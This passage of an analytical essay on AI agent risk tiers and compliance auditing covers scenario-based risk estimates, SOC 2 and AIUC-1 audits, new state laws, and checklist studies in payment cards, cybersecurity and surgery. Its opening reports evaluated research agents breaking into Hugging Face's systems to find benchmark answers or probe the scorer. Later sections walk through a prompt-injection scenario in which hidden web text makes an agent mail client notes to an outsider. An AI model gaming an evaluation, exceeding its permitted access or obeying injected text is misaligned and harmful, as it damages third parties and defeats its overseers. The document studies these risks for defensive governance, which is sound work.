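The incident also suggests that d may be low. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked. OpenAI's agents had also accessed other third-party environments, according to Axios. If a leading AI company can be this slow to recognise its own agents' attack, a smaller company with poorer logs could easily miss one.

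OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is less clear about what the incident implies for ordinary products. According to a section heading in the report, OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the incident is much stronger evidence about lightly guarded test environments than about agents customers can buy. The conference company should not give its own agent a high risk score for breaking into other companies just because OpenAI's research model did so.

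### Whether an attack needs a human attacker

A definition of "documented attack" that requires a human threat actor would exclude the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune describes them as looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets, while METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, but in both accounts no person told them to break in.

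MITRE's top grade has this problem because it depends on a threat actor. An analyst could perhaps count the model as the actor, but that would stretch a term that usually refers to people or groups. The "demonstrated" grade fits no better, since Hugging Face was a real company and not a participant in the test. Similarly, Chin avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks do not clearly involve one.

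A definition that excludes everything that happens in testing has the same problem, because the incident began in an evaluation but reached the systems of a company that was not part of it.

A catalogue would do better to define a documented attack by its effect, as a case where a person or an agent gained access to a system, or damaged it, without the owner's permission. The Hugging Face incident clearly qualifies. The catalogue could record separately whether a person, an agent or both initiated the attack, because the controls differ. Banning a user's account can stop a criminal, but not an agent that has escaped from a test on its own.

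### What makes a scenario credible

A catalogue that accepts scenarios as evidence needs a way to reject bad ones. A good scenario names a path from cause to harm, relies on capabilities that existing systems have, and applies to something the agent is exposed to. Each step should also be falsifiable, meaning someone could check it and find it wrong.

"The agent turns against the company" fails as a scenario because it doesn't specify a path. The conference agent's prompt injection is a better scenario because its path runs from hidden text on a venue's page through the mail tool to an outside address. The agent can already read pages and send mail, so it has the capability. It is also exposed, because it opens pages written by strangers every day. An agent that read only the company's own documents would be much less exposed.

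The company can then try to refute the scenario. If the mail tool rejects every address outside an approved list, the scenario fails at its last step. The team should drop it or rewrite it, perhaps so that one client's notes go to another client. A restriction like this refutes a scenario more reliably than a test of the model does, because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, failing to make a system do something does not prove that it can't.

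Requiring an existing capability is reasonable for an agent that a company is about to deploy. It suits a developer training a more powerful model less well, because the developer must decide on protections before anyone knows what the model can do. That developer may need to extrapolate from earlier models and accept a weaker scenario.

### Putting numbers on a scenario

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method of estimating how likely an accident is from the probabilities of the events that would lead to it. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long used it for accidents that are too rare to count. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to AI by tracing a causal path from some feature of a system to a harm, and then estimating the probability of each step given the steps before it. A simple version of their calculation is:

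P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The conference agent certainly has the capability. Suppose the company guesses that there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent will open a page with a hidden instruction this year, a 10 per cent chance that it will then obey, and a 50 per cent chance that the leaked notes will do serious damage. The estimated chance of serious damage is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. But if each of the three guesses is three times too high, the true figure is about 0.04 per cent.

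Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose from nine bands of likelihood, which differ by orders of magnitude, and six levels of harm. Assessors must also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. For example, if a red team got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, an assessor could cite this as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real use. A developer who disagrees with the result can then challenge a particular step, which partly answers the objection that scenarios cannot be contested.

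Where several scenarios concern the same group of features, Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among them, so that milder scenarios do not dilute a severe one. They also use the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons. Both choices protect against underestimation, but they also crowd the top tier further. Suppose a team assesses 20 minor scenarios and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly placing each one in the top band. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, and the team would then report the mistaken score because it is the highest.

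The paper acknowledges that its estimates rest on subjective judgement, may not be perfectly reproducible, and are hard to validate for events that have never happened. The assessment also takes much time and expertise, and the tool was an early version that had only begun user testing. The conference company could hardly assess every entry in a register this way, but it could assess the two or three scenarios that would hurt it most.

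### The "maximum credible accident"

Nuclear regulators faced the same choice when they had very little accident history. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged proposed reactors partly by their "maximum credible accident", the worst accident it considered believable. The applicant had to show that the reactor's site and safety features would protect the public if that accident happened. The commission could therefore judge a design without waiting for a reactor to fail, and applicants didn't have to plan for every imaginable disaster.

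This approach depended too much on where experts drew the line. The design was based on accidents inside it, so one just outside might receive little attention. The approach also concentrated on large, sudden failures, such as the break of a major pipe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, started with a fairly ordinary malfunction, which became a partial meltdown after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

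Probabilistic risk assessment partly corrected this, because it made engineers examine how small faults and human errors could combine. The precedent supports accepting scenarios as evidence before the first accident, but it is also a reason not to rely on a single worst case. A company that prepared only for a sophisticated attack on its agent could miss the case where the agent misreads a price, an employee carelessly approves the result, and an email goes out that nobody can recall.

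### The Oxford proposal

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss risk tiers for advanced AI. The memo *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It deals with whole AI systems that could cause very large harms, so its proposals apply to entries in an agent catalogue only by analogy. Wisakanto is also a co-author, so the memo's support for quantified risk is less independent than it might seem.

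One proposal defines tiers by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. For example, an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95 per cent chance of the insignificant harm and a 5 per cent chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. Assessors would use numbers where they can, scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and capabilities alone where even scenarios are impossible. Under this scheme, a system can reach a high tier without a documented attack.

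Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that measurement error does not put a borderline system in too low a tier. The buffers should be larger in the higher tiers, where the potential harm is greater, and anyone who wants to shrink them there should face a higher burden of proof.

They are more willing to rely on incidents for cybersecurity. They expect relatively minor harms to appear before major ones, because AI systems will exploit weak targets before hardened ones, and they expect existing reporting arrangements to catch many of the attacks. The Hugging Face incident supports the first expectation, since warning signs appeared weeks in advance, but it supports the second less well, because OpenAI failed to act on those signs.

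### A rule that varies with severity

A tiering rule can combine the two positions by requiring less evidence as a harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. A control is worth buying if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. If a control costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L, the probability of the loss must be greater than C ÷ (f × L), which falls as L grows.

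Suppose a control costs the conference company $5,000 a year and halves the risk. For a loss of $20,000, the control pays for itself only if the loss has at least a 50 per cent chance of happening in a year. For a loss of $2 million, a chance of 0.5 per cent is enough.

The empty record in the earlier calculation set an upper bound of 1 per cent a year for each agent. That is good evidence against a 50 per cent chance, so the company can reasonably wait for a documented attack before spending money on the smaller loss. But the record can't rule out a 0.5 per cent chance, so it doesn't justify ignoring the larger loss. The company would still need a positive reason to think the larger loss possible, and a credible scenario can provide one.

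Applied to the conference agent, the combined rule might look like this:

| Harm | Example | Evidence that is enough to require controls |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easily reversed | A meeting on the wrong day | Documented cases, including the company's own records |
| Serious but mostly recoverable | A client books a poor venue because of a planted preference | A demonstrated attack on a similar agent |
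| Severe or irreversible | Every client's notes go to a stranger | A credible scenario with steps that someone can check |

Under such a rule, OpenAI could have treated an escape from its tests as a top-tier risk without an earlier break-in. An intrusion into another company is severe and hard to undo, and by May OpenAI had evidence for several of the steps. The rule would also leave many imaginable but trivial failures untreated until somebody recorded them.

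Its main weakness is that people end up arguing about severity instead of likelihood. A team that wants a control adopted can describe the harm as catastrophic, and a team that wants to launch can describe it as a nuisance. Wisakanto and colleagues make this problem harder by arguing that, for global catastrophes, the size of the harm and a reasoned, non-trivial plausibility matter more than a precise probability. That is defensible for a very small number of risks, but if people apply it loosely, any scenario will qualify as long as the harm it describes is severe enough.

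Severity is easier to check than likelihood for an ordinary company's agent. The conference company can find out which client notes the agent can read, which addresses it can email and whether anyone can undo its actions. If the agent can open only one client's file at a time, the developer can rule out a scenario in which it leaks every client's notes in a single email.

The cost of the control also matters. An approved list of recipients is cheap and would limit the damage from many different failures, so the company loses little by adopting it for a scenario that never happens. It would need a stronger case before rebuilding the agent as two separate systems. Caputo and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a company may choose any set of measures that brings its risk down to an agreed level, and another in which a regulator prescribes measures for each tier regardless of cost.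 The first suits scenario-based risks better, as long as the company can estimate how much each measure helps, because it doesn't force the company to buy expensive protection on weak evidence.

A scenario should not stay in the top tier indefinitely just because nobody has disproved it. For each entry, the governance team could set a deadline for testing the uncertain steps and name in advance the result that would lower the tier. For the conference agent, finding that the mail tool rejects unlisted addresses would lower it, but the team would have to reassess the tier if anyone later expanded the list.

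## How compliance is declared, evidenced and audited

Once a company decides that a risk requires controls, the agent's developer has to implement them, and somebody else has to check whether they are in place. At the conference company, one of these controls is least-privilege access, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The agent may read the notes on the client it is working for, and it may send mail only to addresses on an approved list.

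### One control from declaration to certificate

The developer starts by declaring the control, usually on a form. The declaration can be false without anyone lying. Suppose the agent logs in through the account of the employee who set it up. The developer sees two permissions in the agent's settings and declares them, but the employee's account can also open the payroll folder. A reviewer who compares the form with the settings will repeat the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer needs a list of everything the account can access.

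The company then supplies evidence. A written policy proves only that somebody decided agents should have few permissions. A copy of the configuration is better, but it shows only the settings at the time it was made. Logs record what the agent did over months, provided they cover every tool and nobody can edit them afterwards. A test result, such as the mail system refusing to send a message to an unlisted address, is direct evidence about the tester's attempts and weaker evidence about what an attacker might try. A reviewer with all four can compare them, and a mismatch between the policy and the logs is often the first sign of trouble.

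Reviewers usually check a sample of records, which can miss a short lapse in a control. Suppose an agent sent 6,000 emails in six months, and 60 of them, or 1 per cent, went to addresses outside its approved list because a technician had switched off the restriction for two days. If a reviewer picks 25 emails at random, the chance of seeing none of the 60 is 0.99^25, or about 78 per cent. The reviewer would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. There is seldom a good reason to sample an agent's emails, because a short script can compare all 6,000 recipients with the list. But the script can check only the emails in the log, and the company under review decides what the log contains.

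Auditors often test an automated control just once because they assume software does the same thing every time. That is reasonable for a rule in the mail system but not for an instruction in the agent's prompt. If the model obeys such an instruction 98 per cent of the time, there is about an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) that ten tests will all succeed. The auditor therefore has to know where the restriction operates before deciding how many tests are enough.

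When a reviewer does find the 60 emails, someone has to judge how serious the lapse was. It was serious if the emails contained client notes, but the company will probably call it small because it covered only two days out of six months. The company may also argue, perhaps correctly, that another control limited the damage. The reviewer can easily give way, and a finding that the restriction failed can end up in the report as a suggestion for improvement.

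A certificate reduces all of this to a sentence or a logo. A customer who sees only the logo will not know about the two days, or that the reviewer examined only one of the company's four agents. The certificate is typically valid for one to three years, but the developer could give the agent a new tool the week after it is issued. For least-privilege access, a change in the agent's permissions is a better reason for a new review than an expiry date.

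### Design and operating effectiveness

A control can be badly designed, or it can be well designed and fail in use. A list of approved email addresses is badly designed if it accepts any address at a large free provider, because an attacker can open an account there in a minute. If the list is sound but a technician switches it off for two days, the problem is its operating effectiveness.

SOC 2 reports, which independent accountants write, treat the two separately. A Type I report covers the design of the controls, and whether the company has implemented them, on one date. A Type II report also covers how the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions. A Type I report should reveal the faulty list, but it would not show the two-day lapse unless its date fell on one of those days. An auditor preparing a Type II report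 would at least have a chance to find the lapse.

A Type I report is a sensible start for a new agent, which has no history to examine. It becomes a problem later, when a salesperson tells a customer that the company "has SOC 2" and the customer doesn't ask which type.

For least-privilege access, the usual evidence in a Type II audit is the access review, in which a manager periodically checks who and what has each permission and removes permissions that are no longer needed. Missing access reviews were among the allegations made in 2026 about Delve, a company that sells compliance software. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of the company's clients, described receiving an email saying that Delve had leaked its clients' audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent.

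IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a writer's allegations that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective although evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing. Delve denies the claims. It says that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denies supplying pre-filled evidence and describes the material as standard templates.

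IANS Research notes that if the allegations about Delve are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real testing. Whether or not they are accurate, a template for an access review does harm only if somebody submits it without doing the review, but the finished document can look the same either way. A customer who doubts a Type II report can ask for the record of one access review, including the permissions the manager chose to remove and the date the system removed them.

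### Certifying an organisation and certifying an agent

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system for AI, within the scope stated on the certificate. The certifier first reviews the organisation's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. It normally carries out a shorter surveillance audit each year, and the organisation needs full recertification after three years.

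The certifier would check whether the conference company has a process for deciding what its AI systems may access, whether somebody is responsible for that process, and whether the company reviews its own work and corrects the problems it finds. The certifier might examine the conference agent or another system as an example. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but it does not certify the agent, which could have access to the payroll folder even if the company's process is excellent.

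AIUC-1 certification applies to the agent itself and requires technical tests. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the standard, says certification requires quarterly red-teaming and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls.

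After an initial comparison with the standard, its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), helps the applicant close the gaps, then runs adversarial tests on the agent in production. These cover prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, among other risks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. An outside auditor then evaluates the evidence. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified. Sensiba also says that no other certification requires as much, a claim that needs some caution because the firm sells these audits.

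For the conference agent, such a test could include planting hidden text on a web page and checking whether the agent leaks the client notes. This would reveal the problem with the payroll folder much faster than reading a policy would. Quarterly tests also limit how long a change can go unnoticed, although if a developer adds a tool the day after a test, the agent could still run for three months before the next one.

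### What the law requires

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must then check every year whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal compliance controls. California and New York have similar laws on frontier models, but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

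The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, defines a large frontier developer narrowly, as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations and explains the methods used. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

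The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, so an auditor can find full compliance with an undemanding document. But the bill strengthens the audit by giving the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. An auditor whom a company hires voluntarily may have to negotiate for that access.

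The bill also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A declaration therefore has some legal weight even before any audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. Bad publicity probably deters companies of this size more than the penalties do.

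In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. He signed SB 813 on the same day. It sets up a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Deb (2026), writing in support of the bills for the philanthropic Omidyar Network, also calls the framework voluntary.

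A registry does not by itself require anyone to hire an auditor. MLex (2026) describes the legislation as a first step towards future audit requirements. It is probably right to set standards for auditors before requiring audits, since a sudden legal demand would otherwise attract unqualified auditors. A CalMatters summary of AB 1405, from before the bill became law, includes an exemption from some of its reporting and independence rules for licensed accountants who meet certain conditions. Accountants already have professional rules on independence, but these do not ensure expertise in language models.

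The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Donald Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

All of this concerns companies that develop frontier models, or auditors who may examine AI systems. The conference company builds its agent on someone else's model, and for most organisations in that position, the pressure to prove compliance comes from a customer's contract, an insurer or their own policy. But a separate California rule requires some ordinary businesses to have cybersecurity audits that test access management, among other controls. PwC's *California makes waves* gives April 2028 as the first deadline for businesses with revenue above $100 million to certify that an audit is complete. A business can reuse work from a SOC 2 Type II report if the report's scope and the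 auditor's independence meet the rule's requirements. Although the rule covers cybersecurity in general, an audit could include an agent that handles personal information.

### Who pays, and who sets the scope

In most of these schemes the company under review hires and pays the auditor and helps decide what the auditor will examine. An auditor who finds a great deal wrong may not get the contract next year. Even an honest auditor may therefore give the company the benefit of the doubt on borderline findings more often than if someone else were paying.

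The company's control over the audit's scope may matter more, because it can use that control without persuading the auditor of anything. The conference company has four agents and could submit only the one with the best controls. In a SOC 2 report, it could also use the carve-out method, which leaves a supplier's controls outside the auditor's examination. If another firm runs the mail system, the approved list might be among the excluded controls. The report would disclose the exclusion, and a careful customer would then ask for the supplier's own report, but a busy customer might miss the disclosure.

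Illinois's engrossed bill addresses part of the problem. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's result. It also sets the audit's minimum scope. But the developer still selects the auditor every year, so a reputation for leniency could win an auditor more work.

AIUC-1 has a different weakness, which is that AIUC helps a customer fix its gaps, runs the technical tests and, according to Sensiba, issues the certificate after receiving the auditor's report. Zeltser describes the issuer as a venture-backed startup and says that the weight of its certificate will depend on the scheme's structure, governance and acceptance in the market. A new issuer needs customers, and may find it hard to fail one it has spent weeks helping to prepare. The outside auditor is a safeguard,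 and a stronger one if the auditor can repeat AIUC's tests instead of only reading the results.

Auditors have reasons to be strict. Accountants can lose their licences, a scandal can ruin a firm, and a body that supervises many auditors can expel the worst. The payment-card industry has had such a body for years, and researchers have tested how well its supervision worked.

### The payment-card study

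The card brands require every shop that handles card data to meet a common Data Security Standard. Large shops need an on-site audit. Most online shops fill in a questionnaire and pay a vendor approved by the industry's Security Standards Council to scan their site from outside each quarter. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested this process by building a shop that should have failed.

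The researchers planted 35 flaws in a working e-commerce site. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of these, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of the 29 before it could pass. The researchers ordered scans from six vendors, four of them approved by the council. They fixed only what each vendor required and ordered new scans until that vendor certified the site. They then counted the remaining flaws.

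| Scanner, as numbered in the study | Price | Approved | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left on the certified site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because one used the other's scanning infrastructure, at about a sixth of the price. They found one more flaw than scanner 5 but left three more on the certified site, because they did not require the researchers to fix every flaw they found. All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which the scanning guidelines treat as grounds for failure, but only two required a fix. In these cases the scanners had good evidence but reached findings that were too weak.

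None of the six scanners found either of the two SQL injection flaws. Rahaman and colleagues accept that such flaws are hard to find from outside, though ZAP, a free scanner, found one of them. They conclude that five of the six scanners did not comply with the guidelines.

The researchers then examined 1,203 live sites that accepted card payments, using their own scanner, which ran only 17 gentle tests to avoid disrupting business. They found that 94 per cent of the sites had at least one violation, 86 per cent had at least one that a shop must fix, and 43 per cent had two or more that it must fix. The scanner seems to have been accurate, since a manual check of its results on 100 randomly chosen sites found one false alarm.

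The results from live shops are weaker evidence about certification than those from the planted flaws, because the researchers could not see the shops' certificates. They assumed that most shops had passed a scan, since banks require one. But a bank may have failed to ask for the report, as the researchers acknowledge, or a shop may have changed its site after the scan. The study also covered only six vendors and no on-site auditors, who can look at internal systems. It does not show that a SOC 2 audit of an agent misses a similar share of faults.

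The study's analysis of the questionnaire may be more relevant to agents. The longest version for shops has 340 questions, of which 271 concern company policies and similar matters that no outsider can check automatically. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69, so the process relies on the shop's word for about nine answers in ten. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card brand might fine a shop after a breach. A company that fills in a customer's form about its agent's permissions is in much the same position, except that its contract may make a false answer costly.

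Rahaman and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They note that a lenient scanner might earn more than a strict one, but the council can correct this because it approves all the scanners. It tests them on sites with planted flaws, changes the tests so that vendors cannot learn the answers, and warns or removes those that do badly. The same method would suit auditors of AI agents. A scheme could give each auditor an agent with excessive permissions, a gap in its logs and an access review that nobody had carried out, and see which of these problems the auditor reports.

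### "The Audit Society"

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offered a broader explanation of why audits can stop checking what they are meant to check. He wrote mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could not easily judge the work of a surgeon or a teacher, so they examined the organisation's own system for controlling that work. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors could examine.

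Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, with a few people producing documents while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may change the work itself, as people concentrate on whatever leaves a record and neglect the rest. He also observed that a scandal rarely discredits auditing, because the usual response is to demand more of it. Since nobody can see what would have happened without an audit, people take much of its value on trust.

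The argument applies well to least-privilege access. An auditor who does not know which permissions an agent needs can still check that a manager signed an access review every quarter. The manager soon learns that auditors check the signature, and can approve 200 permissions in five minutes.

Defenders of auditing reply that even a shallow audit deters bad practice and exposes gross failures. A developer who knows that an auditor will ask for a list of an agent's permissions may revoke the embarrassing ones beforehand. A company that keeps no logs cannot easily hide this from an auditor who asks for last month's logs.

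The payment-card results give this reply some support. The test shop failed all six scans if it had a default database password or directories that visitors could browse. The researchers looked for both faults on the 1,203 live sites and found neither. But 63 per cent of the sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them, a fault that only one of the six scanners had caught on the test shop. Shops appear to have fixed what the scanners enforced. This is not proof, because many would have set a database password anyway. Power would also have predicted these results, since the shops were less careful about faults that most of the scanners missed.

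On both views, what auditors examine matters more than how many audits they do. To find out whether the conference company's access reviews are real, an auditor could skip the signatures and ask how many permissions the last four reviews removed. If they removed none, the next step is to pick a few permissions and ask the agent's developer what each one is for.

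## What a completed checklist shows and what it leaves unproven

Suppose an auditor finds everything in order at the conference company: the agent has only the permissions it needs, the mail tool rejects unlisted addresses, and access reviews actually remove permissions. A client deciding whether to hand over confidential notes will still want to know how much these controls reduce the chance of a leak. Khoo and colleagues left that question about ARC's controls to future work, so the best evidence comes from older checklists in cybersecurity and surgery.

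### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations against basic protections in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware. DSIT, the government's technology department, offers two levels. The basic certificate requires a verified self-assessment, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems.

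In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate. An earlier official figure was 80 per cent fewer claims. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), the comparison group for the 80 per cent figure had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

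Comparing holders of the same policy is sensible because policies differ in what they cover, but organisations still choose whether to certify. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1 per cent, held a certificate. Such a small group could easily contain an unusually high proportion of careful firms.

Suppose one firm in ten is careful and has a 0.5 per cent chance of making a claim in a year, while the others have a 2.5 per cent chance. If 1 per cent of firms certify, all of them careful, and the certificate has no effect, certified firms will still be about 78 per cent less likely to claim than uncertified firms. The real selection bias may be smaller, because not every certified firm is a volunteer. Woods and Seymour (2024) point out in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that some government contracts require Cyber Essentials.

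The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* also surveyed organisations and found that 82 per cent of the certified ones were confident in the protection they got. These organisations had paid for their certificates, so they are unlikely to be neutral judges of them.

Woods and Seymour describe a study by Such and colleagues (2019) that avoided the selection problem by using four hypothetical companies. The researchers drew 200 real software flaws at random from a list of ten thousand. They found that 137 of the flaws could affect the companies, and that the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5 per cent of these.

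The study assumes that firms install patches promptly, but many do not. It also gives every flaw equal weight, although attackers choose the ones that suit them and, by one estimate, only ever exploit about 5 per cent. At that rate, about seven of the 137 flaws would be exploited, and it would matter a great deal whether the two unmitigated flaws were among them.

### Evidence on individual controls

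Woods and Seymour tried to rank security controls by how much harm they prevent in real organisations. They found 18 suitable studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. Reducing what an attacker can reach and quickly installing security patches consistently ranked near the top. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure was 2.92 for managing administrators' access and only 1.44 for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

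None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and some of the results seem to reflect good management rather than the controls themselves. In one data set, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it probably paid less often because they were better prepared in other ways. Confounding can also hide a benefit. Banks invest heavily in controls but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more.

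The paper concludes that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, so mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second seems too strong. In a survey the paper cites, firms with six simple controls, including a strong password policy and up-to-date software, were much less likely to report an attack (42 per cent, against 80 per cent). Selection may explain part of that difference, but a mandate would be worthwhile even if it achieved only a quarter of it.

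Both authors are affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data the review uses. They therefore have unusual access to the evidence and some commercial interest in it, although a firm's own staff can take the measures they rank highest without buying a product.

### Two studies of a surgical checklist

Hospitals offer a useful contrast between introducing a checklist with local teams and requiring one across a whole health system. Staff go through the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist aloud at three points in an operation. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and they count the sponges before the patient leaves the room.

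In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared about 3,700 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent.

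Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) covers more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported very high compliance.

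In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape suggested that staff had probably not used the checklist. Someone can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing, and the form will look the same as one completed properly. Haynes and colleagues had checked what staff did by recording whether each patient received six basic safety measures. The share who received all six rose from about 34 to 57 per cent, so the hospitals with the impressive results were still far from full compliance.

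The comparison supports Leape's explanation but does not prove it, because there are other explanations for the difference. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. The study by Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Ontario's results are also statistically compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death.

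It does suggest that a checklist may work partly by making people talk to one another. At the conference company, the developer and the mail administrator might go through the agent's permissions together and discover that its account can open the payroll folder. The developer would be much less likely to notice this when filling in the form alone on the evening before launch.

### Security problems under perfect compliance

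A checklist may have gaps even if staff take every item seriously. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked in *Compliance Cautions* what could still go wrong in an organisation that complied perfectly. They examined three US standards covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid.

Stevens and colleagues report that six researchers audited the standards line by line and found 148 issues of varying severity. Expert partners in organisations that used the standards then assessed 49 of these issues. They confirmed that 36 were present in their own environments and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

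These figures are counts of weaknesses, not breaches, and the partners assessed only a third of the issues. The study did not compare compliant organisations with non-compliant ones, so it is not evidence that compliance is useless. It does show that an organisation can score perfectly and still have real security problems. Compliance experts also confirmed that organisations commonly use the standards literally as checklists, so gaps in the text are likely to carry over into practice.

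A rule might allow the conference agent to send email only to approved addresses. The company could comply fully and still leave a gap if the agent can also create calendar events, which the rule doesn't cover. A calendar invitation has room for a long description, and the calendar service will deliver it to whatever address the agent enters.

A publisher can correct a written rule, and outsiders can audit a published list line by line, as Stevens and colleagues did, which they could not do with an expert's private judgement. But Stevens and colleagues found no clearly defined process for reporting problems in a standard, and had varying success in getting publishers to revise the text. A catalogue for agents needs such a process even more, because developers keep adding tools that its rules do not mention.

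### Controls that are present but weak

A company can have every control on the list and get little protection from some of them. In a study of ransomware that Woods and Seymour cite, victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without. Victims who could recover their systems paid in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for those who could not. The second result is nearly obvious, but it matters here because checklists tend to ask whether backups exist, and a company can find out whether they work only by trying to restore from them.

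Multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent in a study of individual Microsoft accounts, yet it was the weakest of eleven controls in Marsh's data on whole organisations. This may be because firms adopt it unevenly, for instance by protecting employees' accounts but forgetting an old shared mailbox. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers.

Two organisations can both meet a checklist requirement to have a security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions, and still differ in whether that team catches them. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes red-team exercises by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, at two critical infrastructure operators that had requested the tests. Both had a security operations centre. At the first, CISA's testers broke into several workstations, gained wider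 privileges and moved to other systems without the centre flagging them. At the second, the centre caught and isolated the first attempt.

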